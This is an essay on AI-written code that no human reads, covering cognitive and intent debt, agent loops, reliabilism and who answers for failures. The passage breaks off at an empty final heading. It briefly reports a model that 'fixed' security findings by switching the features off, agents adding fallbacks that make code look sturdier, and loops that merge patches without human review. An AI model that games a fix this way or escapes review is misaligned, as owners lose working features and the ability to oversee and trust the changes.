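# Software that no human understands: when it is acceptable, and which code people should write themselves

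## What it means to understand software, and what has changed

Until recently, people wrote nearly all software by hand. A growing share now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a project's files, edit the code and run tests to complete a programming task. People still read much of what the agents produce. The rest is unread code, which runs in real use although no human has ever read it. Programmers and their employers therefore have to decide where unread code is acceptable and which parts of a system a person should still write, or at least understand.

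In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on such tools, describes teams whose machines write the code, diagnose its faults and repair them. The people treat the software roughly as a doctor treats a patient, monitoring and stabilising it without necessarily understanding it. He has no doubt that this is okay for some software, since not every line deserves a human author and people may well have written worse. He then asks, "But do I want all software to be authored this way?" For the code he cares about, his answer for now is no, though he expects the practice to spread anyway.

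### What a person who understands code can do

Understanding is easier to define by what it lets someone do than by what goes on in their head. A person understands a piece of software if they can explain what it does and why, predict how it will behave in a case nobody has tried, repair it when it fails, and change it safely, all without asking a machine to explain it. The condition about machines comes from Ronacher, who wants to be able to explain his system under pressure, or in an argument with a colleague, without consulting a model first. He concedes that he may not care about this in a few years. But the condition matters in practice because a team that can only understand its code through a machine is stuck if prices rise or trade restrictions cut off the best models. The team also has no independent way of noticing when the machine's explanation is wrong.

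Understanding comes at different depths. Take an invented program that charges subscribers' cards every month.

- **Purpose** is what the program is for: each subscriber pays the right amount once a month, and someone who has cancelled pays nothing.
- **Interface** is what other programs may hand it and what they get back. It takes a customer and an invoice number and returns a receipt or an error, and it never charges the same invoice twice.
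- **Mechanism** is how it keeps that promise. It stores the invoice number before it contacts the bank, and refuses any number it has already stored.
- **Single line** is why one particular statement is the way it is, for instance why the program waits thirty seconds for the bank and not five.

Only someone who knows the mechanism, not just the interface, can predict that a crash between storing the number and contacting the bank will mean the customer is never charged. But the programmer of the sign-up page does not need to know the mechanism until something goes wrong.

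Programmers have always worked without understanding every layer of their software. Vivek Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, calls abstraction a licence to forget. Programmers don't inspect the machine instructions produced by their compiler (the program that translates source code for the processor), and nobody could build an app while holding the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind. Haldar thinks it is sensible to ask that programmers understand the right layer well enough for the decision at hand.

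Software that no one person fully understands is not new. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote about incomprehensible programs in 1976, and Ronacher admits that large systems are often too big for anyone to understand whole. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, cites case studies from the 1980s in which no single developer understood all of a system. She concludes that software has only ever required a team to share enough understanding to change it safely. In the well-designed systems that Ronacher remembers, some engineer always knew which parts were load-bearing (many other parts depended on them, or their failure would do serious harm) and where to find the invariants, the conditions that must always hold, such as "debits equal credits".

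A programmer can forget about the compiler because its maintainers still understand it. The situation is different when no one understands a part of the software. Such code existed before AI, because people leave and teams dissolve, but a person had usually written it. Storey argues that writing even messy code takes effort, and that the effort leaves the writer with at least a partial picture of how it works. A developer who accepts an agent's version of the same code may never form that picture. As a result, there can now be code that no one has ever understood, and agents can produce it faster than people can learn how it works.

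### Naur's theory of what programmers build

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) made the classic argument that a program needs such people. Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can tell which aspect of the world each part of the text corresponds to, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a change fits when someone wants the program to do something new.

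One of Naur's cases concerns a compiler that group A had written and that worked very well. Group B had to write a compiler for a modest extension of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. It had the annotated program text, full documentation, a good deal of written design discussion, and a contract for personal advice from group A. When group A reviewed group B's proposed extensions, it found that in several major cases they ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. Group B had instead added patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Group A's members saw this at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original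 structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur argues that no document can carry a program's theory. He says that to fit a new demand into an old program, a programmer has to see which existing facility the demand resembles, and that nobody can write down criteria for this kind of resemblance, just as nobody can for faces or the taste of wine. He concludes that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He calls a program dead once the team that held its theory has dissolved. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

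The case is too thin to support the word "impossible". It comes from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew, has no comparison group, and shows one motivated team failing to understand good documentation. The argument from resemblance is better, but it only rules out written rules. Software that learns from examples recognises faces without anyone writing down the criteria, so a model might recover a fair part of a program's theory from its text, though that would not help the program's owners understand it. I think most programmers would agree that the practical observation about newcomers holds up. Their changes can all be correct and still gradually damage the design.

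Teams used to take on a new member now and then, but a coding agent is a newcomer of this kind every time someone starts it. In *The Missing Stop Sign*, Storey compares this to Irish crossroads without a stop sign, where the locals all know who has right of way and things go well until a driver arrives from out of town.

### Clean code that nobody understands

Storey divides a software team's problems into three kinds of debt, found in its code, its people and its artifacts. Technical debt consists of shortcuts and muddled structure in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt, which other writers call comprehension debt, is the gap between how well the team understands its software and how well it needs to understand it to do its work. A team has intent debt when it has not adequately recorded its goals, its constraints and the reasons for its decisions in artifacts such as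 design notes, tests or a specification (a statement of what a program must do, separate from the code that does it).

Storey came to this partly through a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code. When she talked it through with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

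That code may well have been messy, so a hypothetical example is clearer. An agent writes the part of an online shop that calculates a 10% sales tax. The functions are short and well named, and every test passes. The code rounds the tax on each item before adding up, so for three items at 94 cents it charges 9 cents three times, or 27 cents, where rounding once at the end would give 28. The shop then opens in another country, and someone asks whether the order of rounding can change. That depends on whether a tax rule requires the current order, whether the accounting system relies on it, or whether the agent simply picked it. The tests are no help, because the agent wrote them to match what the code does, including the 27-cent result. The code has almost no technical debt, but there is cognitive debt, because nobody knows why the tax is rounded this way and someone now needs to know.

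Whether the team can reduce its cognitive debt depends on its intent debt. A developer can look up the reason for a choice in a minute if someone recorded it, but otherwise even careful inspection of the code won't help, because the code contains the choice and not the reason for it. A team can also have low cognitive debt and high intent debt. The founders of a small startup, for example, may know exactly why they built everything as they did but have written none of it down. This works fine until they start to forget or new people join.

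Haldar objects to the word "debt" because he thinks it biases the discussion. Families take out mortgages and companies borrow on purpose, and a startup racing to find customers is right to move fast now and accept more maintenance later. Storey grants much of this, and says her students were right to go for rapid feedback. They still disagree about whether a team knows how much debt it is taking on. Anyone can see messy code, but missing understanding shows up only indirectly, when developers hesitate to touch something or when a change does what nobody expected. Storey also cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who adopted AI output with minimal scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. A team in that state would be especially unlikely to notice its debt.

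None of this has been measured. The triple debt model is a framework supported by a classroom anecdote, and Storey lists how to measure cognitive debt among the open questions. In the meantime, she suggests that teams consider requiring at least one human to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships.

### How an agent works, and where the person drops out

At the centre of a coding agent is a language model, which by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, connects it to tools. A single task runs roughly like this:

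1. A person describes the task, for example adding a second currency to a checkout page.
2. The model asks for a tool, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the request and passes the result back.
3. With that result in view, the model asks for the next step, which may be another file, an edit or a run of the tests.
4. If a test fails, the harness returns the error message and the model edits again.
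5. Eventually the model reports that the task is done and stops.
6. A person reviews the change and accepts it or sends it back.

This is the agent loop. In Ronacher's own practice he also steers while it runs, and learns about the code as he goes.

All this can run inside an outer loop, a program that keeps restarting or redirecting agents and decides, without a person, when the work is done. It takes a task from a queue, starts an agent, waits for it to stop and checks the result. If the result isn't good enough, it can continue the same session with another message, open a new session with different context, or hand the task to another machine. The check may be a set of tests, but often another language model does it. Ronacher notes that the signal from this check need not be objective, only useful enough to drive another round. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude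 Code, says that he no longer prompts Claude and that his job is now to write loops.

People no longer take part in accepting the code. Someone may still have chosen the task and written the loop, and someone may read the code later, but the process doesn't require anyone to read it. Ronacher describes some teams that already handle faults in running systems this way. A machine reads the logs, proposes a cause and writes a patch. Another machine reviews the patch and sometimes merges it into the main version of the code without human supervision.

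He does find loops useful for some work. He used one to port MiniJinja, a template library, to the programming language Go, and he finds them excellent for performance experiments, where a machine can try a change, measure it and discard it. They also suit security scanning. Most of these jobs either translate existing code or produce something nobody intends to keep. He has had little success using loops for lasting code, and complains of defensive fallbacks that make a system look sturdier while it gets harder to follow. This is one programmer's experience and, by his own account, partly a matter of taste.

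Once agents and loops share the work, "a human was involved" becomes too vague to be useful. A human author designs and writes the code. A reviewer reads and judges a change written by someone else or by a machine. A tester runs the program and checks the result against what it should be, and may never open the code. An owner is responsible for the code, responds when it fails and has the authority to change or remove it, but may not have written, reviewed or tested it. In the shop example, a tester knows that the tax comes to 27 cents, a reviewer who reads closely can see the rounding order, and a human author would probably know the reason for it. The owner has to answer to the tax office if the tax is wrong, even if they know none of this.

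Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation, which Haldar cites, argued that automating routine work leaves the human operator with the rare, difficult interventions and takes away the practice needed to handle them. An engineer who only checks an agent's output is in much the same position.

### How much code machines now write

The best-known figures are self-reported by two companies that sell AI models for coding. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic disclosed in the amended filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. The average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026)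 notes that the prospectus does not define "contribution" or give a figure for how much generated code reaches real use without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. By October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling that number "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches, Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports. He prefers to cite results. In the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model, he says, code submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks, in which engineers reverse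 a change after a problem, fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, which reports these figures, rightly adds that they do not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

Nobody has measured the share of code that AI generates across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted with 42% of their code in 2025. The respondents were guessing about their own work, and "assisted" can mean many different amounts of help.

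These figures all count what machines wrote, but none gives the share that no human read, which is the number that matters here. Anthropic's other figure allows a rough calculation. If "volume" means lines, an engineer who added 100 lines a day in 2024 would now add 4,500. Reading them all would take a full eight-hour day at about six seconds a line. Colleagues may share the reading, and individual engineers vary, but it is hard to see how people could be reading most of that code closely enough to explain it. Claude already does some of the reviewing at Anthropic.

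According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the amended filing that it does not expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

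## Whether good behaviour can stand in for understanding

People who ship unread code usually argue that a program which behaves well, in tests and in daily use, already gives its owner most of what understanding would. They point to things that people rely on without understanding, such as a compiler's output, a service that another team wrote, or a drug whose mechanism is unknown. Some add that there is now too much code to read anyway. These arguments need separate answers, because a reply that refutes one often doesn't refute the others.

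### Nobody reads what a compiler produces

In Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026), the engineer Valentina Servile rejects the prediction that written specifications will do to source code what C did to assembly. Programmers once wrote assembly, a readable notation for machine instructions, but most stopped looking at it after languages such as C arrived. Her two main objections to the comparison are that natural language is ambiguous and that agents aren't deterministic.

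The objection about ambiguity is the better one, because an agent makes some decisions that a person has already made by the time a compiler runs. The online shop's agent was asked to "add 10% sales tax". For three items at 94 cents, that request allows a tax of 27 cents if the tax is rounded on each item, or 28 cents if it is added up and then rounded. The agent had to pick one, and it rounded the tax on each item. A line of source code that adds up the tax and then rounds it gives 28 cents, and every correct compiler must preserve that result.

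Servile also points out that a compiler gives the same output for the same input, whereas an agent asked five times for the same feature will probably produce five different solutions. This difference matters less than it seems. Two C compilers turn the same source into different machine code, and nobody minds because the programs give the same results. Even an agent that produced identical code every time would have chosen a rounding order that nobody asked for.

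For the analogy to hold, the specification would have to settle every question that matters, and there would have to be a way to establish that the code follows it, which formal proof can do for some programs. Servile doubts that this would save much work, because specifications start to look like code as they become more precise, and the programmer ends up working in "a worse, more ambiguous programming language". That is too strong as a general rule, since "Return the same items in ascending order" is complete and much shorter than a fast sorting program. But much business software consists of somewhat arbitrary decisions about tax, refunds and permissions, which someone has to write down in some notation.

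InfoQ's *How Code in the Age of Artificial Intelligence Becomes Write-Only and Disposable* covers a QCon London talk by Phillip Mortimer, who would let detailed tests stand in for understanding. The tests define how the software should behave, and when the code goes wrong, the team can keep the tests and regenerate the code. But a list of inputs and expected outputs defines the behaviour only for the cases on the list. Two versions of a shop's software could give the same result for every basket in the tests and still handle refunds differently.

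The analogy works best when an agent translates a program that already exists. Simon Willison, the creator of the data-publishing tool Datasette, describes how Jarred Sumner used agents to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, added more than a million lines and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Nobody could review that much code line by line. But Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, written in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. Anthropic, where Sumner works, put the Rust version into Claude Code in June 2026, and by Sumner's account "barely anyone noticed". The old program and its tests served as the source text, because they already defined most of what the new program should do.

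They only held answers about the past, though. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, asked whether clones of it made by agents would keep up. The agents had converted his 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. During those three weeks or so, the real project had merged over 300 changes, about 200 of them bug fixes that none of the clones had.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the limits of trust in compilers in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The attacker also makes it insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then remove the alterations from the source code, so that anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong, but compiling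 it with the altered compiler will still produce another altered compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Defenders of unread code can fairly cite this, since nobody creates everything they run and so everyone already relies on trust. But the altered login program also passes every test that doesn't try the secret password, so good behaviour is poor evidence against a deliberately hidden fault. David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling, which compiles the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit for bit with the suspect compiler. This check depends on the source having one exact meaning. It has no equivalent for a prompt, because two uncompromised agents would write different programs from the same prompt.

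### Relying on another team

Programmers also depend on colleagues' code that they have never opened. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, gives the example of an image-resizing service that another team hands over. He reads the documentation, resizes some images and starts building on it, and he looks at the code only if something seems wrong. By May 2026 he was treating coding agents much the same way. If he asks for a routine component that queries a database and returns the rows in a standard format, he knows it will be right, and he no longer reads every line, even for software in real use.

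Willison's standard for accepting code changed a lot between March 2025 and August 2026. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, published that March, Willison (2025) said his golden rule for production work was not to commit code he couldn't explain exactly to somebody else. He kept "vibe coding", which he defines as building software without reviewing the code, for low-stakes projects. That October, Willison (2025) began to suspect that a key skill was sensing when close review is unnecessary, an idea he called "deeply uncomfortable". In February 2026 he described adding whole features to his own projects without reading the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in those projects and could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. By August, Willison (2026) said the important thing was being able to verify a change confidently,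 and that looking at every line had never been the most effective way to do that.

Willison hasn't extended this to everything. In September he and Alex Garcia used three AI models to audit Datasette's security, then spent almost a week working on and reviewing the fixes. For most of the faults, one of them was responsible for tests that exposed the problem and the other for the fix, so two people saw each one. In October he left an agent running for more than twelve hours on a database extension. He found the result far too big to review, and wondered what it was worth if he would never put in the time to understand it. His original rule applied to all production code, but his practice now depends on how routine the work is, how much harm a fault could do and how well he can check the result.

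Willison himself worries about comparing an agent to a team of colleagues, because an agent doesn't answer for its work and has no reputation to protect. One could reply that a reputation is useful mainly as evidence, and that an agent can build up a track record too. Willison partly accepts this, since agents keep getting routine work right. But the track record belongs to a particular model, and vendors replace models every few months. Jacob Sansbury's company lets a swarm of agents develop its online game, Spawn, largely on their own. When the company assigned the fixes from a security review to a different model, that model secured the insecure features by switching them all off.

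Willison also worries about the normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation slowly comes to accept breaches of its own standards because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time an agent turns out to be right without supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. The count of successes is also inflated, because code with an undiscovered security hole is counted as a success, and someone who doesn't read the code has fewer chances of finding the hole.

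Willison can also ask the people who wrote the image service if it fails in a way that the documentation doesn't cover, but no person has the answer when the failure is in an agent's unread code.

Programmers used to take a hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests as signs that somebody had put care into a project. These signs are also less useful now. Willison can produce all of them in half an hour, and he can't tell the result from a carefully made project by looking, even when the project is his own. He would rather know that someone has used the software every day for two weeks. This is good evidence, although it only covers the ways that person used it.

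### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is a more demanding precedent, because it has a strict procedure for accepting treatments that nobody understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) used this precedent to defend opaque diagnostic algorithms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments rested on causal theories that later proved wrong. London concludes that rigorous testing is often a better guide than a theory of why a treatment works. Even *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues against any straightforward use of such algorithms, calls this the best objection to its own view.

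Part of the argument about drugs applies well to software. A reviewer can explain convincingly why some code is correct and still be wrong, and a failing test is then better evidence than the explanation. Software is also easier to test than drugs are. A team can run a million tests overnight, release a change to a random 1% of its users, compare them with the rest, and withdraw the change within minutes.

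Programs change, however. A lithium tablet contains the same compound that patients took in the trial, whereas Spawn's agents release a new version at least every hour. The old version's record applies to the new one only if the change didn't affect whatever made the old one work. Rerunning the tests will show whether it did for the cases they cover. For other cases, someone has to know how the program works to judge what the change might have affected.

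Good results in one setting may also not carry over to another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out a reply to London along these lines. People often assume that the effects seen in drug trials carry over to ordinary practice, but a machine-learning model that did well in a trial may do badly at another hospital in the same city because the data there are different. Conventional code doesn't learn from data, so it doesn't have quite the same problem. But while a slightly larger dose of a drug usually has a slightly larger effect, a single unusual character in a customer's name can send a program down a path that has never run before. Attackers also search for the one input in a million that breaks a program, whereas nobody searches for the rare patient whom a drug would kill.

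London's argument also depends on medicine being an unfinished science. He says its causal knowledge is still "in its infancy" and far less complete than that of structural engineering. No one designed the human body, so a doctor often has no explanation to look up. The owner of unread code could find an explanation by reading the code, but hasn't. Leaving it unread can be reasonable, since reading takes time and plenty of software could hardly hurt anyone. But that decision depends on how long the reading would take and how much harm the software could do. London's argument doesn't settle it, because he is defending decisions made without knowledge that no one has.

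### More code than people can read

Joseph Ruscio's *Write-Only Code*, written for Heavybit, an investment firm that backs developer tools, predicts that people will never read a large and growing share of the code in use in big commercial systems. He argues that AI agents will produce too much code for people to keep up with, even where companies want them to. Figures from GitHub, the largest host of software projects, support him on volume. It reported in October 2026 that merged changes had tripled in less than a year to 220 million a month.

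Ruscio compares this with what happened to servers. Engineers used to look after each machine by hand, but now they create machines from a script. If someone logs into a live machine to fix something, a good team treats the machine as tainted and replaces it. He expects "a human had to read this" to become a similar warning sign, or an expensive exception for critical parts. His comparison omits that engineers can throw a server away because they can read the script that builds it. They can't do the same with code unless someone has written an equally exact description of what the code should do.

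Ruscio proposes two measures for managing the change. One is code reading coverage, the fraction of a product's code that people have read. He wants teams to track it partly as a safety signal and partly as a number to reduce carefully over time. The figure would be useful to have, since hardly any company publishes one, but it has problems as a target. It counts a line that decides who may see medical records the same as a line that sets the colour of a button. It also counts skimming as reading, and it doesn't fall when the only person who read the code leaves.

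His other measure, the Slop Radius, is how far unintended behaviour can spread before someone detects or contains it. This is closer to what an owner needs to know. Rick Brewster, the author of the image editor Paint.NET, had Claude write a replacement for a Windows graphics library, some 180,000 lines that he says he can't possibly review. The replacement runs only when people use the program on Wine, a layer that runs Windows software on other systems, so most mistakes in it won't reach his ordinary Windows users. The same amount of unread code in the part that saves people's files would be riskier.

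Mortimer says that human reviewers quickly become the bottleneck. David Poll disputes the premise that review exists mainly to find bugs. He sees it as a way to answer the question "Should this be part of my product?" Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, broadly agrees, and sees review as a way of keeping the whole code base healthy. If they are right, a machine that finds every bug does only part of the reviewer's job. In October 2026, the team behind Claude Code called "did a human read the code?" an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, would catch it. Claude reviews most of that team's changes at least once before a person looks, so that people can focus on higher-level questions.

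Ronacher says projects also face pressure from outside. Attackers and security researchers will run agents against a project continuously, whether or not its maintainers use agents themselves, and some startups will do with five people what used to take fifty. The security pressure is already visible. Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml compiler, saw attempts to exploit a flaw about ten minutes after a fix appeared for public discussion. The file-transfer project rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026.

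None of this requires anyone to ship code they haven't read. Ronacher himself suggests that defenders may need machines only to sort and reproduce the reports, and Datasette's maintainers used models to find faults but had two people look at each one. Cheap automated attacks are even a reason to avoid shipping unread code, because an attacker's agent may examine it more closely than its owner did.

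Competitive pressure is harder to answer, since a company that reads all its code may go out of business before it benefits from its caution. But the gain from speed isn't certain either. James Shore points out that if a team doubles both its output and the cost of maintaining each piece, its total maintenance costs quadruple. Even if the cost per piece stays the same, the total doubles. Agents may well lower that cost, although Servile reports the opposite from her own work, where agents tend to leave code worse than they found it and then make more mistakes in it.

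Ruscio says he is describing what will happen, not what anyone should want. But he also calls it a mistake to treat unread code as a failure of discipline, which is a recommendation and should be kept separate from the prediction. It makes little sense to blame people for something they can't avoid, but it can still be harmful, and the sensible response may be to limit it or change the conditions that produce it. Besides, a team can usually avoid unread code in any particular place. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, advises developers to limit the code their agents generate each day to what they can review. A company might decide that this is too slow, but that is a choice about what speed is worth, and the volume of code elsewhere doesn't force that choice.

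### When an opaque process deserves trust

Philosophers faced this problem earlier with computer simulations. A climate model performs far more steps than anyone could follow, but scientists still want to know whether they are justified in believing its results. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of the process that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of those elements, given the kind of being they are.

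Running code and written code are opaque in different ways. No one can follow the billions of steps that a program takes in a minute, even if they wrote every line. The understanding that programmers value requires only a grasp of the much shorter text that produces those steps. When that text is opaque, it is usually only because nobody has read it, and a person with enough time could. In practice, nobody has time to read several million lines, but someone could normally still understand each component.

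Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that opacity needn't rule out justified belief. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a person may believe the result of a simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for this:

- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the real world.
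- **Robustness analysis:** checks that a result survives when the modeller changes the assumptions or uses a different model.
- **History:** the successes and failures of earlier simulations and methods of the same kind.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the subject and the methods.

Durán and Formanek offer the best philosophical support available for trusting unread code, and each item on their list has a counterpart in software. A team can test the program, compare independent versions of it, look at its record in use and ask experienced engineers. The list does include experts, though. Durán and Formanek drop the demand that someone follow the whole computation, but they don't suppose that nobody involved knows how the system was built.

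The theory also faces a general objection to reliabilism, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Any particular process belongs to many types, and its reliability depends on which type one picks. The process that produced Willison's database component can be described as a coding agent, as this year's version of that agent, or as that version doing a routine job with tests. Its success rate might be 90% under one description and 99.9% under another, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. Programmers face this problem in practice. Returning database rows is routine unless some of the tables are private, and a programmer may have to look at the code to find out which kind of job it was.

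Knowing that a process is reliable doesn't settle what to do with its output either. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical AI and accepted that reliability can justify believing a result without being enough to justify a doctor in acting on it. Knowing how often a system is likely to fail also doesn't help its owner deal with a failure. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, warns that black boxes fail silently and that the people who depend on them have no way to repair them.

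### Which uses of understanding behaviour can replace

A program's record is a good substitute for understanding when predicting what it will do, as long as the future resembles the past. If an image service has resized a million photographs correctly, its owner would learn little more about how it will handle the next ordinary photograph by reading the code. But the subscription program described earlier leaves a customer uncharged if it crashes at the wrong moment, and its owner could not learn this from a year of perfect charges if no crash came at that moment.

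How fully a failure can be repaired depends on the damage it causes. Spawn's developers say they can reverse a broken change within 30 seconds. For a game, that is often as good as a diagnosis, and the owner of an image service can have an agent write a new version. But restoring yesterday's code doesn't return money the program has paid out or retrieve private records that someone has copied. It also doesn't correct months of wrong entries in a ledger, and finding those entries requires knowing what the faulty code did.

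After a change, tests can show that a program has kept its old behaviour, as they did for Bun, but not which parts of that behaviour were worth keeping or what the program should do next. Willison ran into this problem when he got lost in his own projects, even though the features worked. For the same reason, the developer Geoffrey Litt, whose talk Willison recommends, says people need to understand their agents' work well enough to keep taking part in it.

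Good behaviour helps least when someone needs an explanation. If a customer asks why the shop charged 27 cents, it isn't enough to say that the program has always charged that. An agent can read the code and offer a reason, which may well be right, but if nobody at the shop can tell whether it is, the shop can't vouch for the answer it gives the customer.

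## Who answers for software that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that people who depend on a system they can't understand are no longer really deciding anything about it. He was thinking of programs that helped the American military select targets in Vietnam, where an apology would not be enough, as it might be from a shop that can't explain a tax of 27 cents. He returned to the subject in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

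### Decisions by rules that nobody knows

Some programs in Weizenbaum's time were based on explicit theories. Anyone who disputed a result from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, had either found a bug or disagreed with a particular piece of mathematics, and could argue the point. Many programs that governments and armies relied on had no explicit theory behind them. Teams had patched them together over years until they worked, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use.

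Weizenbaum concluded that decisions now depended on rules and criteria that no one knew explicitly, and that nobody could change those rules. A substantial change to a system that no one understands will probably break it, and too many people depend on the system for anyone to abandon it. Policy makers still believed that they made policy. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but the young Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine an author and disagree. He thought that the Pentagon's systems had no author to disagree with, and that responsibility for them had "altogether evaporated".

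The claim about change is much weaker now, since teams routinely change code they haven't read, as Bun's move to another language showed. But a policy maker also needs to know whether the program's present behaviour is right. Suppose a council has an agent write a program to rank families waiting for housing. The request doesn't mention people who move often, and the agent decides to rank a family lower if it has moved twice in a year. The councillors could have this rule removed in an afternoon, but only if they knew it existed. An agent could list the program's rules for them. If the list were complete and someone could check it, the councillors would regain most of what Weizenbaum thought policy makers had lost.

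Weizenbaum also goes too far in saying that no one is responsible. A general who attacks a village because a program selected it has still chosen to rely on the program. Weizenbaum's better point comes from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that although people can in theory criticise a machine, their criticism may come long after it could do any good. Unread code can also be criticised too late. The council's staff could read the ranking program at any time, but they probably won't until a family complains, and by then the flats will have gone to other people.

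In her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg made the argument more precise. She pointed out that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. So the council's programmers can understand the code and its housing officers can understand the policy, while none of them notices the rule about moving house because nobody compares the code with the policy.

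### Many hands, and the responsibility gap

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how accountability can be lost even when everyone understands their own part of the work. Designers, programmers, testers and managers all contribute to a large program, and often no single contribution fully explains the harm it causes. She called this the problem of many hands. Programmers also regard bugs as inevitable, so a harmful bug starts to seem like nobody's fault. Nissenbaum accepted that some errors survive even careful work, but she wanted the profession to set a standard of care so that people could tell those errors from the ones good practice would have caught.

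Coding agents make it harder to apply such a standard. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling who may access other systems. Its AI team's charter forbids people to write or review code. Three engineers design specifications and test scenarios, and agents do the rest. The post raises the question of whether the engineers, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product would be liable if a customer's access controls failed because of an error that no human saw. It adds that AI-built products carry virtually the same warranty disclaimers that vendors used when people wrote and reviewed every line.

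This arrangement makes the problem of many hands easier in one respect, because there are three engineers to question instead of three hundred, and they and their managers chose the process. If it was careless to ship access controls that nobody had read, it is fairly clear who was careless. The engineers and managers may still be unable to say what went wrong. Agents already find and repair many faults, so Stanford Law School's prediction that nobody will know why such software failed or how to fix it is too pessimistic as a general forecast. But the customer would have to take the agent's explanation on trust.

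Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can justly answer for a harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and have a choice. An operating manual normally settles who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it and the manufacturer answers if it does something else. This division fails when a machine keeps learning. Matthias imagined a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this, so by Matthias's principle neither is responsible.

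Unread code mostly falls outside the responsibility gap. Matthias contrasted neural networks with systems built from explicit rules, which people can inspect at any time and correct if necessary. A coding agent's model is a neural network, and nobody can predict exactly what it will write, but it writes ordinary code that the owner can inspect before using. An owner who doesn't look can't claim that no one could have known. That excuse sounds more plausible when an outer loop releases a new version every hour, faster than anyone could read it, but whoever set up the loop is still answerable for it.

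### What the tracing condition demands

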